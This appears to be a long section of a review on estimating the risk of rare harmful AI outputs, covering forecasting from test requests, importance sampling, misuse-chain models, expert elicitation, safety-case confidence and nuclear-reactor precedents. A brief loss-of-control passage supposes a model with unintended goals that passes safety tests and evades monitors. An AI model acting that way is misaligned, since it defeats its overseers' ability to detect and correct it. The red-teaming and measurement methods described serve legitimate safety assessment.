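As a simplified example, suppose the line passes through only two points. The most dangerous of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. If the probability at 1,000 requests had been three times lower, the forecast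 for 100,000 would have been about 1 in 310. A modest error in the highest test results can therefore grow as the line extends.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

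The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, which is much larger than one would expect from these figures. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was a factor of 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

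In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The errors were far smaller, averaging a factor of about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were higher. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one request would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts come without error margins, so they do not supply a confidence level y. A developer could derive a 95% margin from the method's record by finding the factor of error that would have covered the true value in 95% of past forecasts. This margin would apply only to forecasts that extrapolate about as far. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, and they expect the method to extend to billions of requests. However, a trend that is straight over three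 powers of ten is only moderate evidence that it stays straight over six or seven.

The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their approach after seeing what fails would break that assumption. Repeating the forecast during deployment with recent requests would help. Jones and colleagues also suggest using the highest elicitation probability as a running measure of how close a model is to a failure.

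### Estimating very small probabilities inside a model

The forerunner of this work was *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied how to estimate the probability of an event too rare to appear in a reasonable number of tests. The events were harmless. In each, a small model's top choice after random text was a particular token (a word or word fragment). Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times to estimate the tokens' probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

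One method can estimate how often a model outputs a given token without ever observing that output. It records the model's internal state just before the output and splits each state into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of these would produce the token. This estimate assumes that the two parts vary independently. If they don't, it can be too high or too low, and more runs will not reveal the error.

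Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this method tends to overestimate the rarest events on the same tasks. They propose a method that approaches the event in stages instead. For instance, a probability of 1 in 100 million can be the product of eight steps that each have a 1-in-10 chance. At each stage, their method keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. Its estimates were less biased but scattered more from token to token.

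Which method did better depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A regulator would probably prefer overestimates, within reason. The scatter in the errors is a more serious problem for both methods. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to factors of about 4 to over 1,000.

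Even the reference values are uncertain at this level, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification. They tested models with at most four layers, far smaller than commercial ones, and some of the internal states their method generates may not correspond to any possible text.

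A third approach avoids sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of possible inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network. This sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. However, the networks had random weights and simple bell-curve inputs. Training gives a real model structure that a random network lacks, so the result justifies more research but does not yet support a deployment claim.

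### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. The developer builds an altered version of the model that fails more often, collects its answers, and weights each one by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to give it:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P(answer i from the original) / P(answer i from the altered version)

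Here k is the number of answers, and hᵢ is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered version 1 time in 10, with the same mix of harmful answers. In 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate is (50 × 1/1,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. The developer would need about 500,000 answers from the original to see 50 harmful ones.

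Real savings are smaller, because the altered version never has exactly the right mix and the weights vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made five models less likely to refuse by adding a signal to their internal state. For 313 harmful requests, 1,000 weighted answers per request generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

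Testing only one answer per request can miss many harmful responses. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When they drew 10,000 ordinary samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

An estimate for one request is a poor predictor of the risk from similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary answers, and their comparison excluded requests for which none of those answers was harmful. The evidence that the method works is therefore strongest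 for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or more.

Estimates for many requests are more useful, and they can be used in the kind of forecast that Jones and colleagues make. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. Importance sampling makes it possible to measure elicitation probabilities with less compute, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside assessor may not have.

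#### Why a missed kind of failure defeats it

The formula's estimate is correct on average only if the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's behavior into the altered model's. Even then, a harmful answer can be too rare to appear in the sample.

Suppose the original model gives openly harmful answers 1 time in a million and harmful answers disguised as fiction 99 times in a million. The altered version gives open ones 10% of the time but disguised ones only 1 time in a million. In a sample of 1,000 answers from the altered version, the developer will see about 100 open failures and, 99.9% of the time, no disguised ones. The estimate will then be close to 1 in a million, which is a hundred times too low, but it will look precise because the 100 failures agree closely. In the other 0.1%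 of samples, a single disguised answer has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 10. The average over all possible samples is correct, but almost every developer will get an estimate that is far too low.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better overall than extrapolating from internal states, but it has to find inputs that trigger the event. They warn that it will probably fail when such inputs are hard to find. Parulekar and Liu confirm that its estimates often fall to zero for the rarest tokens.

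In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested whether samples collected under one definition of harm could be reused for a broader one. Using a small story-writing model and a toxicity score, they first estimated the chance of a story scoring at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. Two methods that had adapted their sampling to the original threshold, including the one from Angell and colleagues, gave estimates about 60% too low for the new threshold. A developer who broadens a definition of harm should therefore collect new samples rather than reanalyze the old ones.

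Liu and colleagues' own method takes all its text from the original model. It writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the ones that seem to be heading toward harm and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. When they lowered the toxicity threshold, estimates from most versions of the method stayed within a few percent of the reference value. Even in its best setting on another story prompt, however, the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and estimates from single runs varied by more than the quantity being estimated. It can also miss failures that give no early sign.

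Drawing a share of complete answers from the unaltered model protects against the worst errors. If 10% of 30,000 answers come from the unaltered model and none of those 3,000 shows an unexpected kind of failure, the developer can be 95% confident that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, the same as after 3,000 ordinary tests. Any stricter claim about failures that the altered version might miss requires an argument that it doesn't miss them.

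### What a hundredfold error would require

The three approaches differ most in how easily they could be wrong by a large factor. For example, a developer might claim that p is at most 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100.

A system that fails on 1 request in 100 has essentially no chance of passing all 10,000 tests if they are independent and representative. If it did pass, the tests would have to be at fault, for instance because they left out a dangerous kind of request or all resembled one another. An overconfident initial belief in the conservative Bayesian inference could not explain an error that large, but it matters for smaller ones. A system that fails on 1 request in 5,000, twice the limit, would pass about 14% of the time.

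This protection disappears if the limit is much stricter than the tests can check. If the developer had claimed a limit of 1 in 10 million after the same 10,000 tests, a system 100 times worse than that would have passed 90% of the time, and the claim would rest only on the initial belief. To rule out with 95% confidence that a system is 100 times worse than a limit x, a developer needs about 0.03/x tests with no failures. That is 300 tests for a limit of 1 in 10,000, and 300,000 for 1 in 10 million.

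A forecast from the most dangerous requests could be wrong by a factor of 100 without anything unusual happening, since the average error in the main experiments was a factor of 50. Chance variation in the ten highest scores might cause an error that large, as might a style of request that only 1 user in 10,000 tries. A test of 1,000 requests would miss that style 90% of the time, but it would appear about ten times in a deployment with 100,000 requests. These forecasts seem better suited to deciding where to look for problems, or when to stop a deployment, than to showing that a limit has been met.

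For importance sampling to underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 100, about 99% of the original model's failures would have to be of kinds that the altered version almost never produces. This is a stronger condition than a bend in a plotted line, but it is hard to rule out for a model that can fail in ways nobody has imagined. Applying a correct estimate for one wording to a whole topic can also cause an error, and the results for reworded requests show that this error can be far larger than a factor of 100.

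A developer who uses forecasting or importance sampling can still run 0.03/x ordinary tests as a check. For limits down to about 1 in a million, that is 30,000 tests or fewer, which is practical if a machine grades them. The check then depends on the grader, because the ordinary tests, the forecast and the weighted sample will all miss any type of failure that the grader never detects.

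## Estimating risks that cannot be tested directly

Nobody can directly measure how often a model's release leads to a biological attack or to people losing control of an AI system, although developers can count harmful answers to test prompts. Assessors have to estimate such risks indirectly, either by splitting the path to the harm into steps and estimating each one, or by setting out an argument that the system is safe and judging how strongly to believe it. Both methods depend heavily on expert judgment and on the rule for combining separate judgments.

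### A four-step misuse chain

Building a risk model means writing a scenario and estimating how likely each of its steps is. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published work on AI treats these two tasks separately.

Suppose the harm is a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and that a particular model helped to carry out. The unit of exposure is one year. An assessor might describe the path in four steps, with a range for each that has a 90% chance of containing the true value. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

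| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year that use the model | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt gets decisive help despite the safeguards | 1.3% | 4% | 12% |
| Chance that a group with this help makes a working weapon | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that the weapon kills at least 1,000 people | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |

Multiplying the middle values gives 1 in 50,000 per year. To find the uncertainty in that figure, a computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the four values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of results at or below the limit x is the assessor's posterior confidence y.

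The answer depends on whether the four uncertainties are linked. If they are independent, an underestimate in one step will often be offset by an overestimate in another. But a single cause can affect several steps. If the model is more capable than tests showed, for example, it may give more decisive help and also make the weapon easier to build. An assessor who is too optimistic in general will probably be too optimistic about every step.

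If each step follows the lognormal curve used earlier for reactor risks, and ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of any two steps, then

95th percentile = median × 3^√(4 + 12ρ)

The 3 is the ratio of the high value to the middle one in each row.

| Correlation ρ | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 89% |
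| 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 1,500 | 78% |
| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 620 | 73% |

The median is the same in every row, so an assessor who reports only a best guess would miss the difference between rows. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model passes a rule that limits the mean if the uncertainties are independent, but fails it if they are half correlated. It fails a 95% rule in every row, exceeding the limit by a factor of 1.8 in the first row and 16 in the last.

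Multiplying the four high values also gives 1 in 620. That is correct if the uncertainties move together perfectly, but far too pessimistic if they are independent, because all four would then exceed their high values only once in 160,000 draws. Touzet and colleagues recommend modeling the links between uncertainties explicitly, for instance with copulas, which specify how quantities vary together without changing the range of each one. They find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook these links.

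Steps can also depend on each other even if the assessor knows every probability exactly. Suppose that 90% of groups are amateurs with a 1% chance of completing each of two steps, and 10% are skilled groups with a 50% chance at each. About 2.5% of all groups will complete both steps. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 5.9%, by itself gives only 0.35%, about a seventh of the true figure, because it ignores the fact that most groups that complete the first step are skilled. An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of each step for the groups that have completed the earlier ones.

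### Loss of control

A chain for loss of control might begin with a model that has goals its developer did not intend. Testing fails to reveal them, the developer gives the model enough access to do serious harm, and monitoring fails to prevent that harm. These steps are probably more closely linked than those in the misuse chain. A model that can recognize and pass safety tests may well use the same skill to evade monitors, so multiplying the small probabilities of these two failures as if they were independent could greatly understate the risk.

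*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the methods used for power plants don't transfer easily to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee.

The researchers' adaptation gives up some precision to cover more dangers, because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a catalogue of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They take one feature at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while the others stay fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. They then trace paths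 from features to harms, and from harms back to features.

Assessors assign likelihood and severity to coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card. When there is no record of past events, bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but they make a strict limit harder to apply. If an assessor places each of four steps in a band that spans a factor of ten, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest. Such bands may be enough to rank dangers, but often not to determine whether one of them is below x.

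### Estimates for cyberattacks and epidemics

SaferAI, the nonprofit where most of Touzet's co-authors work, published nine quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2025. Each divides a type of attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, used an AI system's scores on two hacking benchmarks to estimate its effect on the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A simulation combined the estimated ranges. The results suggested that AI would enable faster, more effective attacks on more targets, though how it helped varied by scenario.

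This approach connects a capability score to an estimate of harm, and a developer needs that connection to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. The connection is also the weakest part of the approach, because there is little data on how the number of people who attempt an attack changes with a model's benchmark score.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Even with that capability, the estimate fell back to 0.4% if models had stronger safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

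The rise of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the illustrative annual limit of 1 in 10,000 used earlier for all AI, and that limit was for attacks with only 1,000 deaths. The risk would exceed the limit even if the experts' figures were far too high. The survey reports the experts' median estimate, which, like a single assessor's median, is not the mean risk. A few very high estimates could raise the mean well above 1.5%.

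Insurers also have to price events with little or no history. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would probably improve estimates of damage more than estimates of probability, because an insurer can estimate the cost of an attack without knowing how likely it is.

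### Asking experts and scoring their answers

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect such judgments. It begins with a question that has a definite answer, such as whether a stated kind of attack will kill at least 1,000 people in a given year. For uncertain quantities, analysts usually ask each expert for a low, a middle and a high value with stated probabilities. Many ask for the low and high values first, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

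In the *Delphi method*, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The aim is to share information without letting the most senior or confident person dominate. It doesn't always produce agreement. After a Delphi phase, three of the 12 experts whom Bloomfield and colleagues consulted still disagreed sharply with the rest. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, points out that the average failure rates estimated by the other nine seem to spread over two or three orders of magnitude.

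Analysts can check experts by including questions whose answers the analysts already know. An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities should capture about 18 of them. A well-calibrated expert would capture 10 or fewer only about once in 140,000 tries, so a score that low is strong evidence of poor calibration. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow, and none to those who score too badly. The known questions must resemble the real one, because a virologist who gives good ranges for infection rates may still be poor at estimating how many terrorists will try to make a virus.

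The rule for combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose three experts put a risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The median and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, are both 1 in 10,000, but the ordinary average is about 1 in 300. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the system passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. If the assessor thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the ordinary average is the mean risk and is the figure to compare with a limit on the mean.

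Experiments have usually found that people's ranges are too narrow. This can badly distort a criterion that relies on 95% confidence. Suppose an expert says that the median risk is 1 in a million and the 95th percentile is 10 in a million, but that this expert's "95%" upper values have contained the truth only 80% of the time. If the true curve is lognormal with the same median, the real 95th percentile is

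10^(1.645 / 0.842) ≈ 90 in a million

and the mean rises from 2.7 to 42 in a million. A correction of this kind needs a record of the expert's past answers, which few AI risk assessors have.

The limited evidence on AI forecasts suggests that experts have expected new capabilities to arrive later than they did. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance, and skilled forecasters a 2.3% chance, that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. In the epidemic survey, most experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, already did. Experts could be wrong about capabilities, as in these two cases, and still be right about how often capable models lead to mass deaths. No such events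 have happened, so those forecasts can't be checked in the same way.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried replacing the human panel with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned each copy a professional role, such as economist or futurist, and ran up to five Delphi rounds. On 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users. The panel was wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

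The method is cheap, and others can repeat it. But 50 copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent people. The method also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds, whether or not those answers were right. Good calibration on general news questions doesn't show that the panel can judge whether a company's safeguards will work.

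### Putting a number on a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It repeatedly divides a top claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The top claim might be that the risk is at most x, which an assessor believes with confidence y. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer can therefore claim a lower bound x with less confidence or a higher one with more.

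They tried to calculate this confidence for part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The part they chose claims that the developer can take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack. It rests on three smaller claims:

- monitoring will detect the attack within one day
- staff will update the safety case within five days of detection
- the developer will take the model offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds

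Each of the three claims depends on evidence and on a *side-claim*, a condition under which the evidence supports the claim. A fourth side-claim covers the step from these claims to the conclusion, so there are seven components.

Using illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, and values for the side-claims too, Barrett and colleagues compared two rules. Multiplying all the probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the conclusion. The other rule adds up the doubts, where a claim held with 90% confidence has a doubt of 10%. The total was more than 100%, so this rule guaranteed no confidence at all. To reach 95%, each component would need about 99.3% under either rule:

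0.95^(1/7) ≈ 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

This was a small part of a larger argument. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims that depend on human behavior, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

They took both rules from Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe in detail. Barrett and colleagues state that the sum of doubts assumes independent claims, but it doesn't. If a conclusion needs n claims with confidences c₁ to cₙ, the worst case is that their doubts never overlap, and so

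confidence ≥ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)

When an argument needs several claims to be true, the probability that they all are is at least one minus the sum of their probabilities of being false. This *Fréchet bound* holds however the claims depend on each other. For three claims at 95% each, the bound is 85%. Assuming independence and multiplying the probabilities gives 85.7%, so the assumption makes little difference when all the claims are strong and all are necessary.

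Independence matters much more when two arguments separately support the same conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, consider a claim about software supported by testing, at 95% confidence, and by automated analysis of the code, at 90%. If the doubts about the two arguments are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%. Without that assumption, confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 95%, the higher of the two figures. A developer who has both test results and evidence from a model's internals also has to decide whether to assume independence.

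Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. They apply the formulas to three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, with any dependence | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and earlier ones make later ones more likely | 76% |
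| Each covers an equal share of the possible situations | 85% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, with any dependence | At least 90% |
| Each supports the whole conclusion, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

With a required confidence of 95%, only the last row passes. An assessor's opinion of how the claims are related can therefore matter more than the confidence in any one of them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the two older rules for general use, because those rules make confidence fall as an argument gets larger, whatever its structure. But they find that multiplication is correct for Barrett and colleagues' example, since each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Leaving out the fourth side-claim, they get about 22%.

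Multiplying by the confidence in a side-claim can understate the overall confidence. The software example multiplies the combined confidence of 99.5% by an assumed 90% confidence that the two arguments are diverse enough, which gives about 89.5%, less than the 95% that testing alone provides. But if the arguments are not independent, the developer loses only the benefit of combining them, and the test results still count.

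### Counterexamples and the reply

The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; journal version 2017) examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Graydon and Holloway took the worked examples that the methods' inventors had published, changed a few inputs and looked for absurd results, which they found for nine of the 12 methods. For two of the other three, they found no published example they could reproduce.

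In one test, a system had 21 hazards, each covered by good evidence, and the method scored support for the safety claim at 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence on one hazard with strongly unfavorable evidence. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other 20 hazards masked the change. When they relabeled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.08.

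In another method, 85% confidence that engineers had found all the hazards led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Cutting the first figure to 0.1% lowered the second only to 86.4%. A third method scored a hazard log partly on whether different people had written and checked it and whether there was information about their competence, so a log written and checked by two engineers known to be incompetent could get a very high score.

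One method rated how often a system failed and how severe its failures were as two separate distributions. It gave identical results for a system whose worst failures were extremely rare and one whose worst failures were common, although the second had at least 100,000 times the risk. Rating likelihood and severity for an AI system as a whole, instead of for each scenario, could lead to the same mistake.

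Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown that these methods give trustworthy answers when ordinary safety analysts use them, though they do not dispute probability theory itself. The only direct evidence was an experiment with 31 students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. They propose three better tests, which would check whether different analysts get similar answers, whether harmless changes in how an argument is written leave the answer unchanged, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

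Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids the counterexamples because it doesn't calculate anything until assessors have judged the argument logically sound. A claim with strong evidence against it would fail at that stage, and the assessment would stop. They also multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so doubt about the list of hazards has its full effect. With 90% confidence in the other claims, their result falls from 76.5% to about 0.1% when confidence in the list falls from 85% to 0.1%. (They misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%, which doesn't affect the argument.)

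This answers the last objection well, but the answer to the first depends on the soundness check. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a developer has dealt with each of 19 hazards and 80% confident about the twentieth. Someone might well accept 80% as enough to call that claim true. An equal-weight average then gives 98%, which is the right probability that the developer has dealt with the next hazard to occur if all 20 are equally likely. But confidence that the developer has dealt with all 20 hazards can't be above 80%, and could be as low as 61%, the Fréchet lower bound.

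Splitting a claim into smaller ones can also change the average. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would justify less confidence. Their own weighted formula is a better answer. If the weak claim keeps half the weight because it still covers half the risk, the result stays at 72.5% however the first claim is split, though the assessor then has to defend the weights.

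Graydon and Holloway showed that a formula can look reasonable in its inventor's example and fail badly in a similar case. Bloomfield and Rushby showed that such failures can be avoided, and that some bounds are valid however the claims depend on each other. They haven't shown that assessors would reliably catch unsound arguments, or that the probabilities used in the bounds are accurate. The soundness check may be especially hard to pass for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in their 2022 report that it may be impossible to justify claims about machine learning systems after the fact, because such systems lack a design that would explain why the claims should be true.

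The two sides disagree less about practical use than the dispute suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly want to use the numbers to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has yet justified relying on the numbers to decide whether to deploy a critical system. A rule that requires 95% confidence in a safety case would rely on them for that decision.

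*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) marks each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numerical confidence. An assessor may call a claim true or false if the evidence points clearly one way, has an uncontroversial interpretation, comes from a trusted source and results from sound methods. An assessor may also assume a claim if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. If the justification for a step in the argument isn't true, the step's conclusion becomes uncertain. In the paper's example, a machine learning tool finds cracks as well as experts who look at the same photographs. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection remains uncertain.

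With this approach, 20 strong claims can't hide a weak one, and the result doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Hafver and colleagues had not yet tested it on real cases. For an advanced AI system, the answer would probably be "uncertain" nearly every time, whether the assessor thought the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 20 or 1 in 20,000. The assessor would then send the developer back to gather more evidence, which is reasonable if waiting does little harm. A regulator who has to choose between two uncertain systems, or between releasing a model and leaving people with a more dangerous one, would still need some estimate of each risk.

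## False precision and errors in the argument

Some critics of numerical risk estimates object to figures given without their uncertainty, such as "1 in a million". Others object to any figure for a risk that nobody can measure, however wide the error bars. Stating a confidence level y addresses only the first objection, and only partly, because assessors usually calculate y within an argument that may itself be wrong.

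### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full calculation of the risk from US nuclear power plants. According to a history from the American Nuclear Society, one official had wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced the sequences of equipment failures and human errors that could melt a reactor's core, estimated a probability for each step, and combined them to get about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The press release, which the NRC (1979) quoted in a policy statement, put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year.

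After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. The study team had given too little weight to single events that disable several safety systems at once, but also no credit to operators who improvise their way out of an accident. But the reviewers were sure that the study "greatly understated" its error bounds, which they blamed on poor data, doubtful statistical methods and the difficulty of quantifying failures with a common cause. They were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study team had concluded. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought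 Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

Operating experience could not show whether the study's figure was right. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 100 per reactor-year on the probability of a melt. The study's figure was 200 times lower, and any claim that the probability was below 1 in 100 depended on the study's calculation. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by operating experience.

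In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported using the method more widely. Staff could use it to compare two designs or rank the causes of accidents, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

The accident at Three Mile Island, ten weeks later, suggests that this distinction was sensible. The accident involved a small leak and human error. Rasmussen's team had identified both as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study was useful for showing where reactors were weak, even though nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

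Defenders of the study accepted the criticism of its error bars too. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews for the electric power industry, concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow. An error of that size can make a stated confidence level much too high. Suppose an assessor puts the 95th percentile at 5 times the median when it should be 65 times. If the true distribution is lognormal, the value labeled "95%" deserves only about 74% confidence.

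### Calculated and observed meltdowns

Reactors have run long enough to allow a rough check of calculated meltdown rates. The book chapter *General Conclusions* counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one every 1,300 reactor-years. Safety assessments typically calculate one per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, a rate roughly 10 to 100 times lower. If the true rate had been 1 in 10,000 for every reactor, the chance of 11 or more meltdowns would have been less than one in a million.

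The comparison is not entirely fair. One tsunami caused the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, so they were not independent. But even nine independent meltdowns would have had only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening if the calculations were right. A stronger objection to the comparison is that the record includes old designs and badly run plants, while each assessment describes a particular plant, often a newer one. The calculations could therefore be right for the best plants but still mislead anyone who applies them to the whole industry.

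In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) judge that such assessments are weakest at estimating the absolute level of risk, and recommend combining them with statistics on past events. They use near misses, which are common enough for statistical analysis.

### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

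Estimates for single parts differed just as widely. An independent consultant put the probability of a main engine failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000.

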